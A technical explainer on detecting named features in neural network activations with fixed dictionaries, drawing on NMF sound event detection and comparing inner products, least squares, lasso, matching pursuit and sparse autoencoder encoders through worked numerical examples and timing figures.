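# Detecting known features in neural network activations with fixed dictionaries of components

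## What does it mean to detect a known feature with a fixed dictionary?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers to the next. In a large language model, each layer passes on one list for every word or piece of a word in the text, and each list often contains several thousand numbers. Researchers call this list an activation. The same numbers carry information about the language of the text, its topic, its tone, the grammatical role of the current word and much else, so reading any one of these from the activation requires separating it from the rest.

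Detection with a fixed dictionary is one approach to that problem. The analyst starts with a set of reference vectors, each standing for one property, and estimates how much of each the activation contains. A large amount of a vector counts as evidence that its property is present, and an amount near zero counts as evidence that it is absent. Part of the interest in this method comes from AI safety. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot verify that it lacks one, and they give this as one reason for looking inside the model. A reading near zero may not be enough to verify that a capability is absent, because it covers only one activation on one input, and only properties that have a reference vector.

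### The model in symbols

Let h be the activation, a vector of d numbers. A feature is a property of the input or of the model's state that h may encode, for instance "this passage is about pathogens". A component, d_j, is one fixed vector of the same length as h that stands for one feature; much of the literature says "atom" instead. Put m components side by side as columns and they form the dictionary, D, a matrix with d rows and m columns. The coefficient z_j is the estimated amount of component j in the activation, and the whole list of coefficients, z, is the code. The method rests on the equation

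h = Dz + r = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + r

where r, the residual, is what remains of h after one subtracts the fitted components. In most applications nearly all the coefficients are zero. The components with non-zero coefficients make up the support of the code, and their number, k, is its sparsity.

The residual r contains features for which D has no component, noise, and any part of the activation that does not behave like a sum of fixed vectors. A large residual suggests that the dictionary lacks something, but a small or even zero residual does not show that the coefficients measure the features they are labeled with. Once the columns of D span all d dimensions, every possible h, even a random one, has some set of positive and negative coefficients that gives r = 0.

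Some of the literature uses "feature" in a stricter sense. Barez and colleagues define it as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts the presence of a concept and plays a causal role, so that moving the activation along the structure changes the model's behavior. Detection requires only prediction, so a component can be an excellent indicator that a text concerns pathogens even if the network doesn't use the component's direction.

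### Obtaining the dictionary and then freezing it

We first obtain D, either from examples of each feature or from many unlabelled activations. We then keep D fixed, so only z varies between inputs.

Freezing D keeps the meaning of each column the same across inputs, so a single threshold on a coefficient can be used for all of them. It also makes the optimization easier. Lee and Seung note in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* that the squared error of such a fit is convex in either factor alone but not in both together. When D is known, any minimum found by searching for z is therefore the best possible fit, although several codes may fit equally well, which is a separate problem. A joint search for D and z can get stuck in a worse minimum. However, a frozen dictionary cannot add a column for a new feature.

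Detection also differs from discovery, though both use dictionaries. In detection, the analyst names the feature beforehand, has a component for it, and checks whether the feature is present in each input. Each answer is right or wrong, so the analyst can count misses and false alarms if labelled examples are available. In discovery, the analyst learns a dictionary without labels and then tries to work out what its components represent. The analyst has no known answers to check these interpretations against, and a component may not represent anything a person can name. Once someone has matched a discovered component to the feature of interest, it can be used for detection.

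### Where the method was routine: sound event detection

The procedure was a standard tool for finding sounds in recordings before it was used in network interpretability. Sound event detection means listing which sounds occur in a recording and when, including sounds that overlap. It usually starts from a spectrogram, a matrix whose columns are short time frames and whose rows are frequency bands. Each entry is a non-negative number giving the strength of the sound in that band at that moment. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates such a matrix V by a product WH of two smaller matrices that also have no negative entries. The columns of W are characteristic spectra, and each column of H gives the amount of each spectrum in one frame. W is therefore the dictionary D, and each column of H is a code z. The audio literature calls the entries of H "activations", whereas in interpretability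 the activations are the vector being analysed.

SoundSoftware's *Audio Event Detection baseline system using NMF (MATLAB)* shows the whole recipe in its simplest form. The program learns a dictionary by NMF from labelled recordings of isolated sounds, freezes it, and decomposes the unlabelled recording over it. It then adds up the coefficients of all the components that belong to one class of sound and compares the total with a threshold. (A class generally has several components here, since a cough or a spoken sentence does not have one constant spectrum.)

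The organisers of DCASE, a public competition in detecting and classifying acoustic scenes and events, used a system of this type as the baseline in 2016. According to DCASE's *Sound event detection in synthetic audio*, entrants received twenty isolated recordings of each of eleven office sounds, including coughs, door slams, ringing phones and turning pages, and had to find the same kinds of sound in synthetic two-minute mixtures. The baseline computed a spectrum every 10 milliseconds, ran thirty updates of the coefficients, and set the threshold at 1.0. It then smoothed the output with a 90-millisecond filter, discarded events shorter than 60 milliseconds, and allowed at most five simultaneous events.

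The results of the second stage depend heavily on the first. *Modelling of Sound Events with Hidden Imbalances Based on Clustering and Separate* (Narisetty, Komatsu and Kondo, 2019) shows this with a small example. The training set for "piano" held ten one-second recordings of a three-note chord and a single half-second recording of one of its notes, C4, alone. Ordinary NMF with two components used both for the chord, one for its low frequencies and one for its high ones, and across a hundred random starts it almost always failed to reconstruct the lone note. When the researchers first sorted the spectra into clusters and learned components for each cluster separately, more than three quarters of the starts succeeded. Ordinary NMF failed because the training data contained too little of the lone note to influence a fit that minimises total error, and nothing in the second stage could have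 made up for that.

### A worked example

The second stage can be done by hand in a small example with three frequency bands and two known sounds. The sounds have components w₁ = (2, 1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1, 2), so the first is low, the second is high, and they share the middle band. The recording gives the mixture v = (2, 3, 4), and we want to find the amounts z₁ and z₂ for which z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ = v.

Lee and Seung give a rule that multiplies each coefficient by a ratio:

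z ← z × (Wᵀv) / (WᵀWz)

where the multiplication and division go entry by entry. The numerator holds the inner product of each component with the data, and the denominator the inner product of each component with the current reconstruction Wz. Where the data match a component better than the reconstruction does, the ratio exceeds one and the coefficient grows. Where the match is worse, it shrinks. Coefficients never turn negative, and Lee and Seung prove that the squared error never rises.

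Each component's numerator is the same at every step. It is 2×2 + 1×3 + 0×4 = 7 for w₁ and 0×2 + 1×3 + 2×4 = 11 for w₂. At the starting point z = (1, 1), the reconstruction is (2, 2, 2). Its inner product with either component is 6, so the first update gives (7/6, 11/6), or about (1.17, 1.83). Further updates go as follows.

| Update | Coefficients z | Reconstruction Wz | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
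| Start | (1, 1) | (2, 2, 2) | 5 |
| 1 | (1.17, 1.83) | (2.33, 3.00, 3.67) | 0.22 |
| 2 | (1.07, 1.95) | (2.13, 3.02, 3.90) | 0.027 |
| 3 | (1.02, 1.98) | (2.05, 3.01, 3.97) | 0.004 |

The coefficients converge to (1, 2), and the residual is zero because w₁ + 2w₂ = (2, 3, 4). Detecting a sound from these coefficients also requires a threshold. At 0.5 both sounds count as present, while at 1.5 only the second does. The decomposition doesn't determine the threshold, so someone has to choose it using examples.

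A method that takes less computation is to skip the iteration, take the inner product of v with each component, and divide by the component's squared length, which is 5 for both. This gives 7/5 = 1.4 and 11/5 = 2.2 instead of 1 and 2. Both figures are too high because w₁ and w₂ overlap in the middle band, so each sound adds a fifth of its own amount to the reading of the other. This false signal is called interference.

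Interference does the most damage when a sound is absent. If the recording holds two units of the second sound and none of the first, then v = (0, 2, 4), and the inner product still gives 0.4 for the first sound. The joint fit assigns all the energy in the middle band to the second sound, so the correct coefficient for the first is zero. The multiplicative rule approaches zero slowly and never reaches it (five updates from the same start leave 0.08), which is one reason to set a threshold above zero.

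### When the recording contains something unknown

Now suppose the recording contains two units of the second sound, none of the first, and a hum that is missing from the dictionary. The hum occupies only the lowest band, (1, 0, 0), so the mixture is v = (1, 2, 4). The best non-negative fit over w₁ and w₂ is about (0.42, 1.92). The first sound gets a coefficient of 0.42 even though it is absent, because w₁ is the only component with anything in the lowest band. This error is hard to notice from the residual, which keeps only one sixth of the hum's energy. The rest has gone into the coefficients.

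Komatsu, Toizumi and colleagues (2016), in *Acoustic Event Detection Method Using Semi-Supervised Non-Negative Matrix Factorization with a Mixture*, describe this failure in real recordings: a fixed dictionary has to express unknown spectra by means of the known ones, and the false coefficients then spoil the detection. Their remedy goes by the name of semi-supervised NMF. They leave the event components W frozen and append a few extra columns Wₙ whose entries are free. On each test recording the algorithm updates the free columns and all the coefficients in turn, to fit

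V ≈ WH + WₙHₙ

and then passes on only H, the coefficients of the known events. The free columns take up background that the frozen ones fit badly, and the detector ignores them. In the small example, a free column that came to equal (1, 0, 0) would restore the correct answer, with 0 for the first sound, 2 for the second and 1 for the hum. The idea was older than the 2016 competition. Smaragdis, Raj and Shashanka, in *Supervised and Semi-Supervised Separation of Sounds from Single-Channel Mixtures*, had already distinguished the case where the analyst has a model of every type of sound in the mixture from the case where a model exists only for the target, or only for the interference.

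Given a single vector v, a free column could become v, and the fit would be perfect with every event coefficient at zero. The method works on a recording because a few free columns have to fit many frames, so they must represent patterns that recur across frames. Komatsu and colleagues used between one and ten free columns in their competition entry, depending on the class of sound. Narisetty and colleagues used one, alongside 96 frozen components for sixteen sounds.

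Komatsu and colleagues compared the method with and without the free columns by F-measure, a score that penalises both missed events and false alarms. The free columns raised the score by 4.7 points when the events were 6 decibels louder than the background, 7.7 points when the two were equally loud, and 11.1 points when the background was 6 decibels louder. The gain should grow with the noise if the explanation is right. The differences between sounds are also consistent with it. The score for turning pages rose by 24.4 points, while those for door slams, drawers and knocks did not change, and Komatsu and colleagues suspect that the sounds that benefited are those whose components the noise easily activates. The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers picked the number of free columns that scored best for each class.

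The competition results also suggest that unlisted sounds were a bigger problem than listed sounds that mask one another. In *Sound Event Detection in Synthetic Audio*, Lafay, Benetos and Lagrange (2017) rescored all the systems on 54 test mixtures, counting an event as found if the reported start fell within 200 milliseconds of the true one. The plain NMF baseline scored 21%. The entry by Komatsu and colleagues scored 71%, which was not significantly different from the scores of three entries built on neural networks. Background loudness significantly affected the scores. The number of events and the presence of overlaps had no significant effect on average, although four systems, including Komatsu's, did worse on overlapping sounds. The three systems that did not explicitly account for the background, including the baseline, came last.

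We can't attribute the whole fifty-point gap to the free columns, because Komatsu's entry also had a differently built dictionary, a separate noise-suppression step, and a trained linear classifier instead of the threshold. Many dictionary systems make that last substitution, so their final decision comes from a classifier that takes the code as its input. The method had lost prominence in audio by 2019, when *Non-Negative Matrix Factorization-Convolutional Neural Network (NMF-CNN) for Sound Event Detection* (Chan, Chin and Li) described deep learning as the norm in the field.

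### What changes with network activations

The equation h = Dz + r also applies to a neural network, but activations and components can have negative entries. The multiplicative rule then breaks down, because a negative inner product flips the sign of a coefficient and a denominator can pass through zero. Signed components can also cancel, whereas NMF models the sounds in a spectrogram as only ever adding. Two large contributions in opposite directions may therefore almost disappear from h. Many dictionaries for networks still require non-negative coefficients while allowing negative entries in the components, and this case has its own algorithms.

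Dictionaries for networks are also typically overcomplete, meaning that the number of components m exceeds the activation dimension d, whereas in NMF the number of components is usually smaller than the number of frequency bands. The motivation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network encodes more features than its activation has dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions. This would explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, since such mixed neurons can arise in other ways and dictionary methods can find interpretable features without superposition.

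An overcomplete dictionary can leave it unclear whether a feature is present. To see how, suppose we add a third component, w₃ = (1, 1, 1), to the two in the worked example above. The mixture (2, 3, 4) then equals both w₁ + 2w₂ and w₂ + 2w₃. Both codes fit perfectly and use two components, but the first sound is present in only one of them. This happens because w₃ is half the sum of w₁ and w₂. Three components in three dimensions need not depend on one another in this way, but some such dependence is unavoidable when there are more components than dimensions. Determining the coefficients from the data then requires a further assumption, usually that few of them are non-zero.

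Using a fixed dictionary also assumes that the signal is a sum of components. Even in audio this is an approximation. In *Supervised and Unsupervised Speech Enhancement Using Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Mohammadiha, Smaragdis and Leijon (2013) concatenate a speech dictionary and a noise dictionary and hold both fixed. They concede that the additivity of spectrograms is "not justified completely" but assume it because the results are satisfactory. The corresponding assumption for networks is the linear representation hypothesis, that an activation is approximately a sum of feature directions, each weighted by the value of its feature. The strong version of the hypothesis covers all concepts, while the weak version covers only some. Barez and colleagues regard it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and the cases where it fails need separate treatment.

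The hypothesis seems somewhat plausible at first because the main channel of transformers, the networks behind current language models, carries a running sum of the outputs of earlier parts of the network. But those outputs need not correspond to features.

This claim is often paired with a stronger one, called linear accessibility, which is that a single inner product can recover each feature's value. Barez and colleagues include an approximate form of linear accessibility in their definition of the linear representation hypothesis, but the first claim can hold without the second. In the example above, the mixture is exactly a sum, yet the inner product gives 1.4 instead of 1. The size of the error depends on how much the directions overlap and how many features are active together.

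The most important practical difference from detecting sounds is that nobody can record a feature in isolation, as one can record a cough in a quiet room. Any text about pathogens also has a language, a register, a length and an author's purpose, all of which affect the activation.

Medical audio is an intermediate case, where reference signals exist but are imperfect. In *Noisy Neonatal Chest Sound Separation for High-Quality Heart and Lung Sounds*, Grooby, Sitaula and colleagues (2022) separated newborns' heartbeats from their breathing, although no stethoscope picks up one without the other. To get references, they filtered recordings to 50–250 hertz for the heart and 200–1,000 hertz for the lungs, had three clinicians and four engineers rate the results, and kept the seventeen heart signals and nine lung signals that sounded cleanest. They then added a free component for noises outside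 the training set. On artificial mixtures, their methods beat the best existing one by 2.7 to 11.6 decibels, though the mixtures were made from those same filtered signals. On real recordings, the improvement was 0.40 to 1.12 points on a five-point quality scale. Imperfect references can evidently work, but the filters relied on prior knowledge of each sound's frequency range, and we have no such knowledge about a language model's features.

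Researchers use two tools in place of the isolated recording. One is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained to detect one property from labelled examples of activations with and without it. The probe requires no dictionary and no model of what else the activation contains. It shows what information one can decode from the activation, not necessarily what the network uses.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns an overcomplete dictionary from unlabelled activations, together with an encoder that estimates the whole code in one pass. Classical dictionary methods solve a new problem for every activation, and Barez and colleagues say that SAEs use an encoder because of the computation this would require at the scale of modern language models. An SAE's components have no labels, so anyone who wants to detect a known feature must first find the matching component.

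## How are the coefficients computed once the dictionary is fixed?

Once D is fixed, methods for estimating z range from a single inner product to an optimisation that runs for hundreds of steps on every activation. They can give different answers about which features are present, even when the dictionary is perfect and the data contain no noise. Most of them fail at least once in an example with only two dimensions and three components.

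Let the components be d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). All three have length one, and d₃ overlaps with both of the others: its inner product is 0.6 with d₁ and 0.8 with d₂. The activation contains two units of d₁, one unit of d₃ and none of d₂, so

h = 2d₁ + d₃ = (2.6, 0.8)

and the correct code is (2, 0, 1). Since this dictionary is overcomplete, other codes fit h exactly too, and all the exact codes have the form

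z = (2.6 − 0.6t, 0.8 − 0.8t, t)

for some number t. The true code has t = 1. At t = 0 the code is (2.6, 0.8, 0), in which d₂ is present and d₃ is absent.

### One inner product

The cheapest estimate of a coefficient is the inner product of its component with the activation, d_jᵀh. It takes d multiplications and needs no other part of the dictionary. Here the three readings are 2.6, 0.8 and 2.2, which wrongly suggests that some d₂ is present. For components of length one, and with no residual, the reading is

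d_jᵀh = z_j + Σ (d_jᵀd_i) z_i, summed over every other component i

where the sum is the interference. The 0.8 for d₂ comes entirely from d₃.

A threshold of 1 would give the right answer on this activation, but no threshold on d₂'s reading works for every input. Three units of d₃ alone give d₂ a reading of 2.4, which is higher than the reading of 1 from one unit of d₂ alone.

Researchers still use inner products when they care about a single concept. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) uses a dictionary with one component for each entry in a language model's vocabulary. To check whether a word's concept is present, the paper takes the inner product or cosine similarity of the activation with that word's component and compares it with a threshold. It uses least squares and a sparse decomposition for other purposes.

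### Least squares

Least squares fits all the coefficients together, by minimising the squared error ‖h − Dz‖². If the components are linearly independent, which requires m to be no larger than d, there is one solution:

z = (DᵀD)⁻¹Dᵀh

The matrix DᵀD holds the inner products between components, and multiplying by its inverse removes the interference. If an analyst knew that only d₁ and d₃ could be present, they would put just those two in D, and the formula would turn the readings 2.6 and 2.2 into exactly 2 and 1. Gurnee and colleagues use this two-component form to replace the concept of one word with that of another. They estimate the coefficients of both words, swap them, and leave the part of the activation orthogonal to both components unchanged.

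With an overcomplete dictionary, DᵀD has no inverse. The usual substitute is the minimum-norm solution, which is the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. When D spans all d dimensions, it is

z = Dᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹h

For the example this gives (1.94, −0.08, 1.10). The squares add up to 4.98, slightly less than the 5 of the true code.

That result is close to correct mostly by luck. If the activation contains one unit of d₃ and nothing else, the same formula gives (0.3, 0.4, 0.5), so three features appear to be present when only one is. Dividing an amount among overlapping components lowers the sum of squares, so the minimum-norm solution tends to spread each feature over all the components that resemble it. In a dictionary with thousands of components, hardly any coefficient would be zero.

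Since D never changes, the analyst can compute Dᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹ once and store it. Each coefficient is then the inner product of the activation with a fixed vector, which for d₂ is (−0.24, 0.68). This takes no more computation than the naive reading.

### Non-negative least squares

Non-negative least squares minimises the same squared error but requires every coefficient to be at least zero, as many dictionaries for networks do. It has no closed-form solution, so a solver has to iterate. For example, the solver can repeatedly take a small step that reduces the error and then set any negative coefficients to zero.

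In the example, the non-negativity constraint rules out the minimum-norm solution but leaves every value of t from 0 to 1. The codes (2.6, 0.8, 0), (2.3, 0.4, 0.5) and (2, 0, 1) are all non-negative and have zero error. The solver's algorithm and starting point determine which code it returns, so the reading for d₂ could be anything from 0 to 0.8. A detector's reading should not depend on those choices. The constraint is more useful once something else has reduced the number of candidate components.

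### The lasso

The lasso adds a cost for using coefficients at all. It minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ Σ|z_j|

where λ is a positive number that the analyst chooses. The second term is the L1 penalty. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, describe using this objective with the dictionary of a trained SAE: keep the decoder, discard the encoder, and optimise the coefficients afresh for each activation.

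When λ is very small, the fit is almost exact, and the penalty only determines which exact fit is chosen. In the example, the coefficients of a non-negative code sum to 3.4 − 0.4t. This sum is 3.4 for the wrong pair and 3 for the right pair, so the lasso selects the right pair, d₁ and d₃.

The lasso would be wrong if the activation had instead been made of 2.6 units of d₁ and 0.8 units of d₂. That activation is also (2.6, 0.8), so the lasso would still return d₁ and d₃. No estimator that receives only h and D can be right in both cases. The lasso relies on an assumption about which codes are likely. Whether such a tie can arise depends on the number of active features and the overlaps between components.

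A standard way to solve the lasso is ISTA, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm. Each iteration has two parts:

1. Take a gradient step on the squared error: z ← z + 2ηDᵀ(h − Dz), where η is the step size.
2. Shrink: move every coefficient towards zero by ηλ, and set it to exactly zero if it was closer to zero than that. In the non-negative version, any negative coefficient also becomes zero.

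The algorithm converges if η is at most 1/(2L), where L is the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD. In the example L = 2, so η can be 1/4. With λ = 0.32, each iteration then subtracts 0.08 from every coefficient. Starting from zero, the first three iterations give (1.22, 0.32, 1.02), (1.52, 0.07, 1.04) and (1.67, 0, 1.05). The false reading for d₂ falls to zero on the third iteration and stays there. The other two coefficients converge to 1.9 and 0.9.

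Shrinkage produces exact zeros. O'Neill and colleagues instead minimise the objective with ordinary gradient steps, which generally leave small non-zero values, so the analyst would need another threshold to decide which features are absent.

ISTA can be slow, since its worst-case error in the objective falls only in proportion to 1/t after t iterations. FISTA, the fast version that Beck and Teboulle published in 2009, improves this to 1/t² at almost no extra cost. It applies the same two operations, but starts each iteration from a point slightly beyond the latest estimate, in the direction of the last change:

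y = z_new + ((s − 1)/s_new)(z_new − z_old)

Here s starts at 1 and is updated by s_new = (1 + √(1 + 4s²))/2. When the minimum is unique, FISTA and ISTA both reach it, so the choice between them affects only how long the computation takes.

### Matching pursuit and its relatives

The analyst can also limit the number of non-zero coefficients directly, by finding the best fit that uses at most k components. Trying every combination is impractical, since a dictionary of 4,096 components contains 8.4 million pairs and more than 11 billion triples. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) notes that the general problem is NP-hard. Greedy methods avoid this search by adding one component at a time.

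Matching pursuit starts with all coefficients at zero and the residual r equal to h. It computes the inner product of each component with r and selects the component with the largest. It adds that inner product to the component's coefficient, subtracts the component scaled by the inner product from r, and repeats the search with the new residual. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* that each step leaves a residual that is orthogonal to the component just selected and shorter than the previous residual.

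Matching pursuit suits dictionaries without an encoder. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025) builds a dictionary from stored activations, adding the ones that matching pursuit approximates worst with the components collected so far.

Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) selects components in the same way but then refits all the selected coefficients by least squares before computing the new residual. If we remove d₂ from the example dictionary, both methods start with 2.6 units of d₁, which leaves a residual of (0, 0.8), and then select d₃. Matching pursuit gives d₃ a coefficient of 0.64 and leaves the coefficient of d₁ at 2.6, although the correct values are 1 for d₃ and 2 for d₁. It needs many more steps, some of them negative corrections to d₁, to approach those values. A version that accepts only positive inner products stops at 2.6 and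 0.64. OMP refits both coefficients after selecting d₃ and gets the correct values at once.

OMP fails when d₂ is in the dictionary. After it selects d₁, the residual (0, 0.8) has an inner product of 0.8 with d₂ and 0.64 with d₃, so it selects d₂. The refit gives the coefficients (2.6, 0.8, 0), which are wrong even though the error is zero. The greedy search isn't the only cause, because the right and wrong pairs of components fit equally well.

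Gradient pursuit is a cheaper approximation to OMP. After each selection it takes one gradient step on the selected coefficients instead of solving for them completely. If D_S contains the selected components and g = D_Sᵀr is the gradient direction, the update is

z_S ← z_S + αg, with α = ‖g‖² / ‖D_S g‖²

This α is the step length that reduces the error most in the direction g. A non-negative version also sets negative coefficients to zero.

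In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) combine greedy selection with non-negative least squares. They select the component with the largest positive inner product, refit all the selected coefficients with none allowed to be negative, and repeat until they have fifty components or no positive inner product remains.

The choice between the lasso and a greedy method does not always matter. In *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors*, gradient pursuit selected two SAE components to represent a direction associated with refusing requests in the language model Phi-3 Mini. FISTA selected the same components when the researchers tuned its penalty to leave only two. This was a single vector, though, and an average direction is probably easier to decompose than an activation from one position in a text.

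### The SAE encoder

An SAE replaces the search with a function learned in advance. Its encoder computes

z = σ(W(h − b) + c)

where W is a matrix with one row per latent, b and c are learned vectors of constants, and σ is a simple rule that sets most of the results to zero. Three rules are common:

- ReLU keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero.
- JumpReLU keeps a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold, and sets it to zero otherwise.
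- Top-k keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero.

Some SAEs use the components as the rows of W. If we do that in the example and set b to zero, W(h − b) is the list of inner products, 2.6, 0.8 and 2.2. With a constant of −1, ReLU gives (1.6, 0, 1.2). JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 and top-k with k = 2 both give (2.6, 0, 2.2). All three methods select the right pair of components, which OMP did not, but their coefficients are wrong.

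The result is different when the activation consists of three units of d₃ alone, which gives inner products of 1.8, 2.4 and 3 with d₁, d₂ and d₃. Top-k with k = 2 reports d₂ as well as d₃, and the ReLU and JumpReLU encoders report all three. OMP selects d₃ first, which leaves a residual of zero, so it can stop with the correct answer.

A ReLU encoder performs the same operations as the first iteration of ISTA for the non-negative lasso, starting from zero. Both multiply the activation by a matrix, subtract a constant and set negative results to zero. Later ISTA iterations compare the reconstruction with the activation and correct the first iteration's errors. The encoder has no such step, so training has to make its single pass as accurate as possible on typical inputs.

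Training can help by making the rows of W differ from the components. For example, a row of (0, 1.25) for d₃ gives the correct value of 1 on our activation, but it gives 1.25 on one unit of d₂ alone, where the correct value is 0. O'Neill and colleagues prove that an encoder that applies one matrix product and one simple rule cannot recover every sparse code, even where a better method could.

### Why a list of the largest inner products repeats itself

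A common way to describe an activation is to list the components that have the largest inner products with it. Such a list often contains several versions of one concept. Suppose a dictionary has components for "pathogen" and "pathogens" whose inner product with each other is 0.95, and the activation contains two units of "pathogen". Their inner products with the activation are 2 and 1.9, so both will be near the top of the list. Matching pursuit selects "pathogen" and subtracts its two units, which leaves an inner product of zero for "pathogens", so the remaining selections can go to other concepts.

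Wang and Reid compared two ways of selecting words in three language models, using dictionaries with a component for each vocabulary entry. They counted how often a reading included two words that differed only in capitalization or a plural ending. This happened in 30–37% of readings when they took the top eight words from a direct readout, and in 0.1–0.3% when they used greedy selection with refitting. The two methods also chose mostly different words.

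The choice between top-eight lists and sparse decomposition affected one of Wang and Reid's findings. They asked Qwen3.6-27B what the largest land animal eats, and counted the related concepts that the model named in its reply and those it did not. In the top-eight lists, the unnamed concepts became about four times rarer, relative to the named ones, in the last layers. With the sparse decomposition, the ratio of unnamed to named concepts stayed flat or rose. Wang and Reid conclude that competition for the eight places caused the apparent decline.

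Costa and colleagues found a similar pattern with SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits. An SAE that used matching pursuit as its encoder learned a dictionary whose components overlapped more than those of four ordinary SAEs, but the components it selected for any given image overlapped less.

Reducing repetition can make a detector miss a feature. If an analyst monitors "pathogens" and the algorithm assigns the whole amount to "pathogen", the monitored coefficient is zero, whereas the inner product would have detected the feature. One remedy is to group near-duplicates and add their coefficients, as the NMF baseline for sound detection did with the several components of each sound.

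### What happens to weak features

The lasso's penalty lowers the coefficients it doesn't set to zero. For a single component of length one, the estimate is the true amount minus λ/2, or zero if the true amount is smaller than λ/2. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) call this effect shrinkage in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. They illustrate it with one feature whose true value is 1, for which the estimate is 1/2 when λ = 1.

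| λ | Estimated code | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | (2, 0, 1) | Correct |
| 0.32 | (1.9, 0, 0.9) | Right pair, slightly low |
| 1.6 | (1.5, 0, 0.5) | Right pair, with d₃ at half its true value |
| 3.2 | (1, 0, 0) | d₃ is missing |

If the penalty has left the right components in the code, the analyst can undo the shrinkage by refitting those components with ordinary least squares. In the first three rows this gives exactly (2, 0, 1). In the last row the penalty has already removed d₃, and refitting cannot restore it. Shrinkage alone need not harm a detector, because the analyst can lower the threshold to match. The larger problem is that a weak feature and an absent one both get a coefficient of zero.

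SAEs trained with the same penalty have the same problem. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that the penalty is needed to select which latents are active, but only adds error to the estimates of how active they are. Their Gated SAE separates these two steps and applies the penalty only to the selection. With the weight sharing they use, its encoder is equivalent to a JumpReLU encoder, which leaves the values it keeps unchanged. They also warn that rescaling the output of an ordinary SAE may not be enough, because the penalty can distort the learned directions as well as the sizes of the activations.

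Fixing k avoids the penalty, but a poorly chosen k also causes errors. If OMP may use only one component in the example, it returns 2.6 units of d₁, which omits the weaker feature and adds part of its contribution to the coefficient of the stronger one. If k is too large, the algorithm uses the extra components to fit noise or content that the dictionary does not cover. A top-k encoder also has to use the same k for simple and complicated inputs, whereas a pursuit method can stop once the residual is small.

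Stopping early may not be enough to exclude absent concepts. Wang and Reid found that even fifty components explained only 4.3% of the variance in the activations of Qwen3.6-27B. The large residual meant there was always another component to select, so an absent concept could still appear in the code with a tiny coefficient. They therefore counted a component only if its coefficient exceeded a set fraction of the activation's length.

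The result can depend heavily on that fraction. In a test of how many words from a list a model held at once, the estimate for Qwen3.6-27B was 2.0 with no threshold, 1.9 with a 1% threshold and 0.1 with a 5% threshold. The corresponding estimates for Ouro-2.6B, a smaller model that passes each input through the same layers four times, were 4.9, 4.9 and 4.8. Estimates that change little with the threshold, like Ouro's, deserve more confidence.

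### How much the careful methods cost

The number of multiplications is a rough measure of the computation required. The table uses an activation of 512 numbers, a dictionary of 4,096 components and k = 64.

| Method | Main work per activation | Approximate multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| Inner product, one component | d | 512 |
| Minimum-norm least squares, all components | d × m | 2.1 million |
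| SAE encoder, all latents | d × m | 2.1 million |
| ISTA or FISTA | 2 × d × m per iteration | 4.2 million per iteration |
| Matching pursuit | k × d × m | 134 million |
| OMP | k × d × m, plus the refits | 134 million or more |

Computing a single latent of a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder takes only one row of W and roughly one inner product, but a top-k encoder has to compute every latent to find the largest ones.

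By this count, OMP should take somewhat more than 64 times as long as the encoder, but the measured difference is far larger. In a paper for a July 2026 workshop, Mendoza-Smith timed both methods on activations from layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a small language model, using the dimensions above and a single A10G graphics card. He compared an ordinary SAE with Expander SAEs, whose components each have only a few non-zero entries, at positions fixed before training.

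| Non-zero entries per component | Encoder, activations per second | OMP, activations per second | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 (ordinary SAE) | 2,249,358 | 207 | 10,867× |
| 200 | 1,930,422 | 542 | 3,556× |
| 50 | 1,916,684 | 2,245 | 854× |
| 7 | 1,798,710 | 11,587 | 155× |

A more optimised program for the components with seven entries processed about 13,300 activations per second, which is 135 times slower than the encoder. The program exploits the empty positions in these components, so this smaller gap does not apply to ordinary SAEs.

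Mendoza-Smith attributes the large gaps mainly to OMP having to finish each of its 64 selections before it can begin the next, whereas a graphics card can encode thousands of activations in one large matrix product. The time each selection takes evidently matters too, since OMP also makes 64 selections with the seven-entry components but is 56 times faster with them than with the ordinary dictionary.

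There are compromises between the two. With the seven-entry components, selecting four at a time instead of one raised the speed to about 54,000 activations per second and barely increased the reconstruction error. Selecting all 64 at once and then refitting them was only 2.6 times slower than the encoder and reconstructed the activations slightly better.

At the measured speeds, an ordinary SAE's encoder processes a million activations in less than half a second, while OMP takes about 80 minutes. This implementation of OMP is therefore too slow to monitor every token of a model in heavy use. But it takes only about 24 seconds on a test set of five thousand activations, which is fast enough to use alongside the encoder when a particular reading matters.

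## How many features can be told apart in one activation?

In the example with three components in two dimensions, two sparse codes fit the same activation exactly, so no estimator can determine which is right. The dictionary and the number of active features determine whether only one sparse code fits. Reading each feature with a single inner product can also require far more dimensions than fitting the features jointly.

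### When only one sparse code fits

When D has more columns than rows, some non-zero list of coefficients n satisfies Dn = 0. In the example, n = (−0.6, −0.8, 1) does, because d₃ equals 0.6d₁ + 0.8d₂. Adding any multiple of n to an exact code leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so an activation with one exact code has infinitely many.

Most of those codes use many components. Suppose two different codes, each with at most k non-zero coefficients, produce the same activation. Their difference has at most 2k non-zero coefficients, and D maps it to zero. So if D maps no list with between 1 and 2k non-zero coefficients to zero, each activation has at most one code with k or fewer non-zero coefficients.

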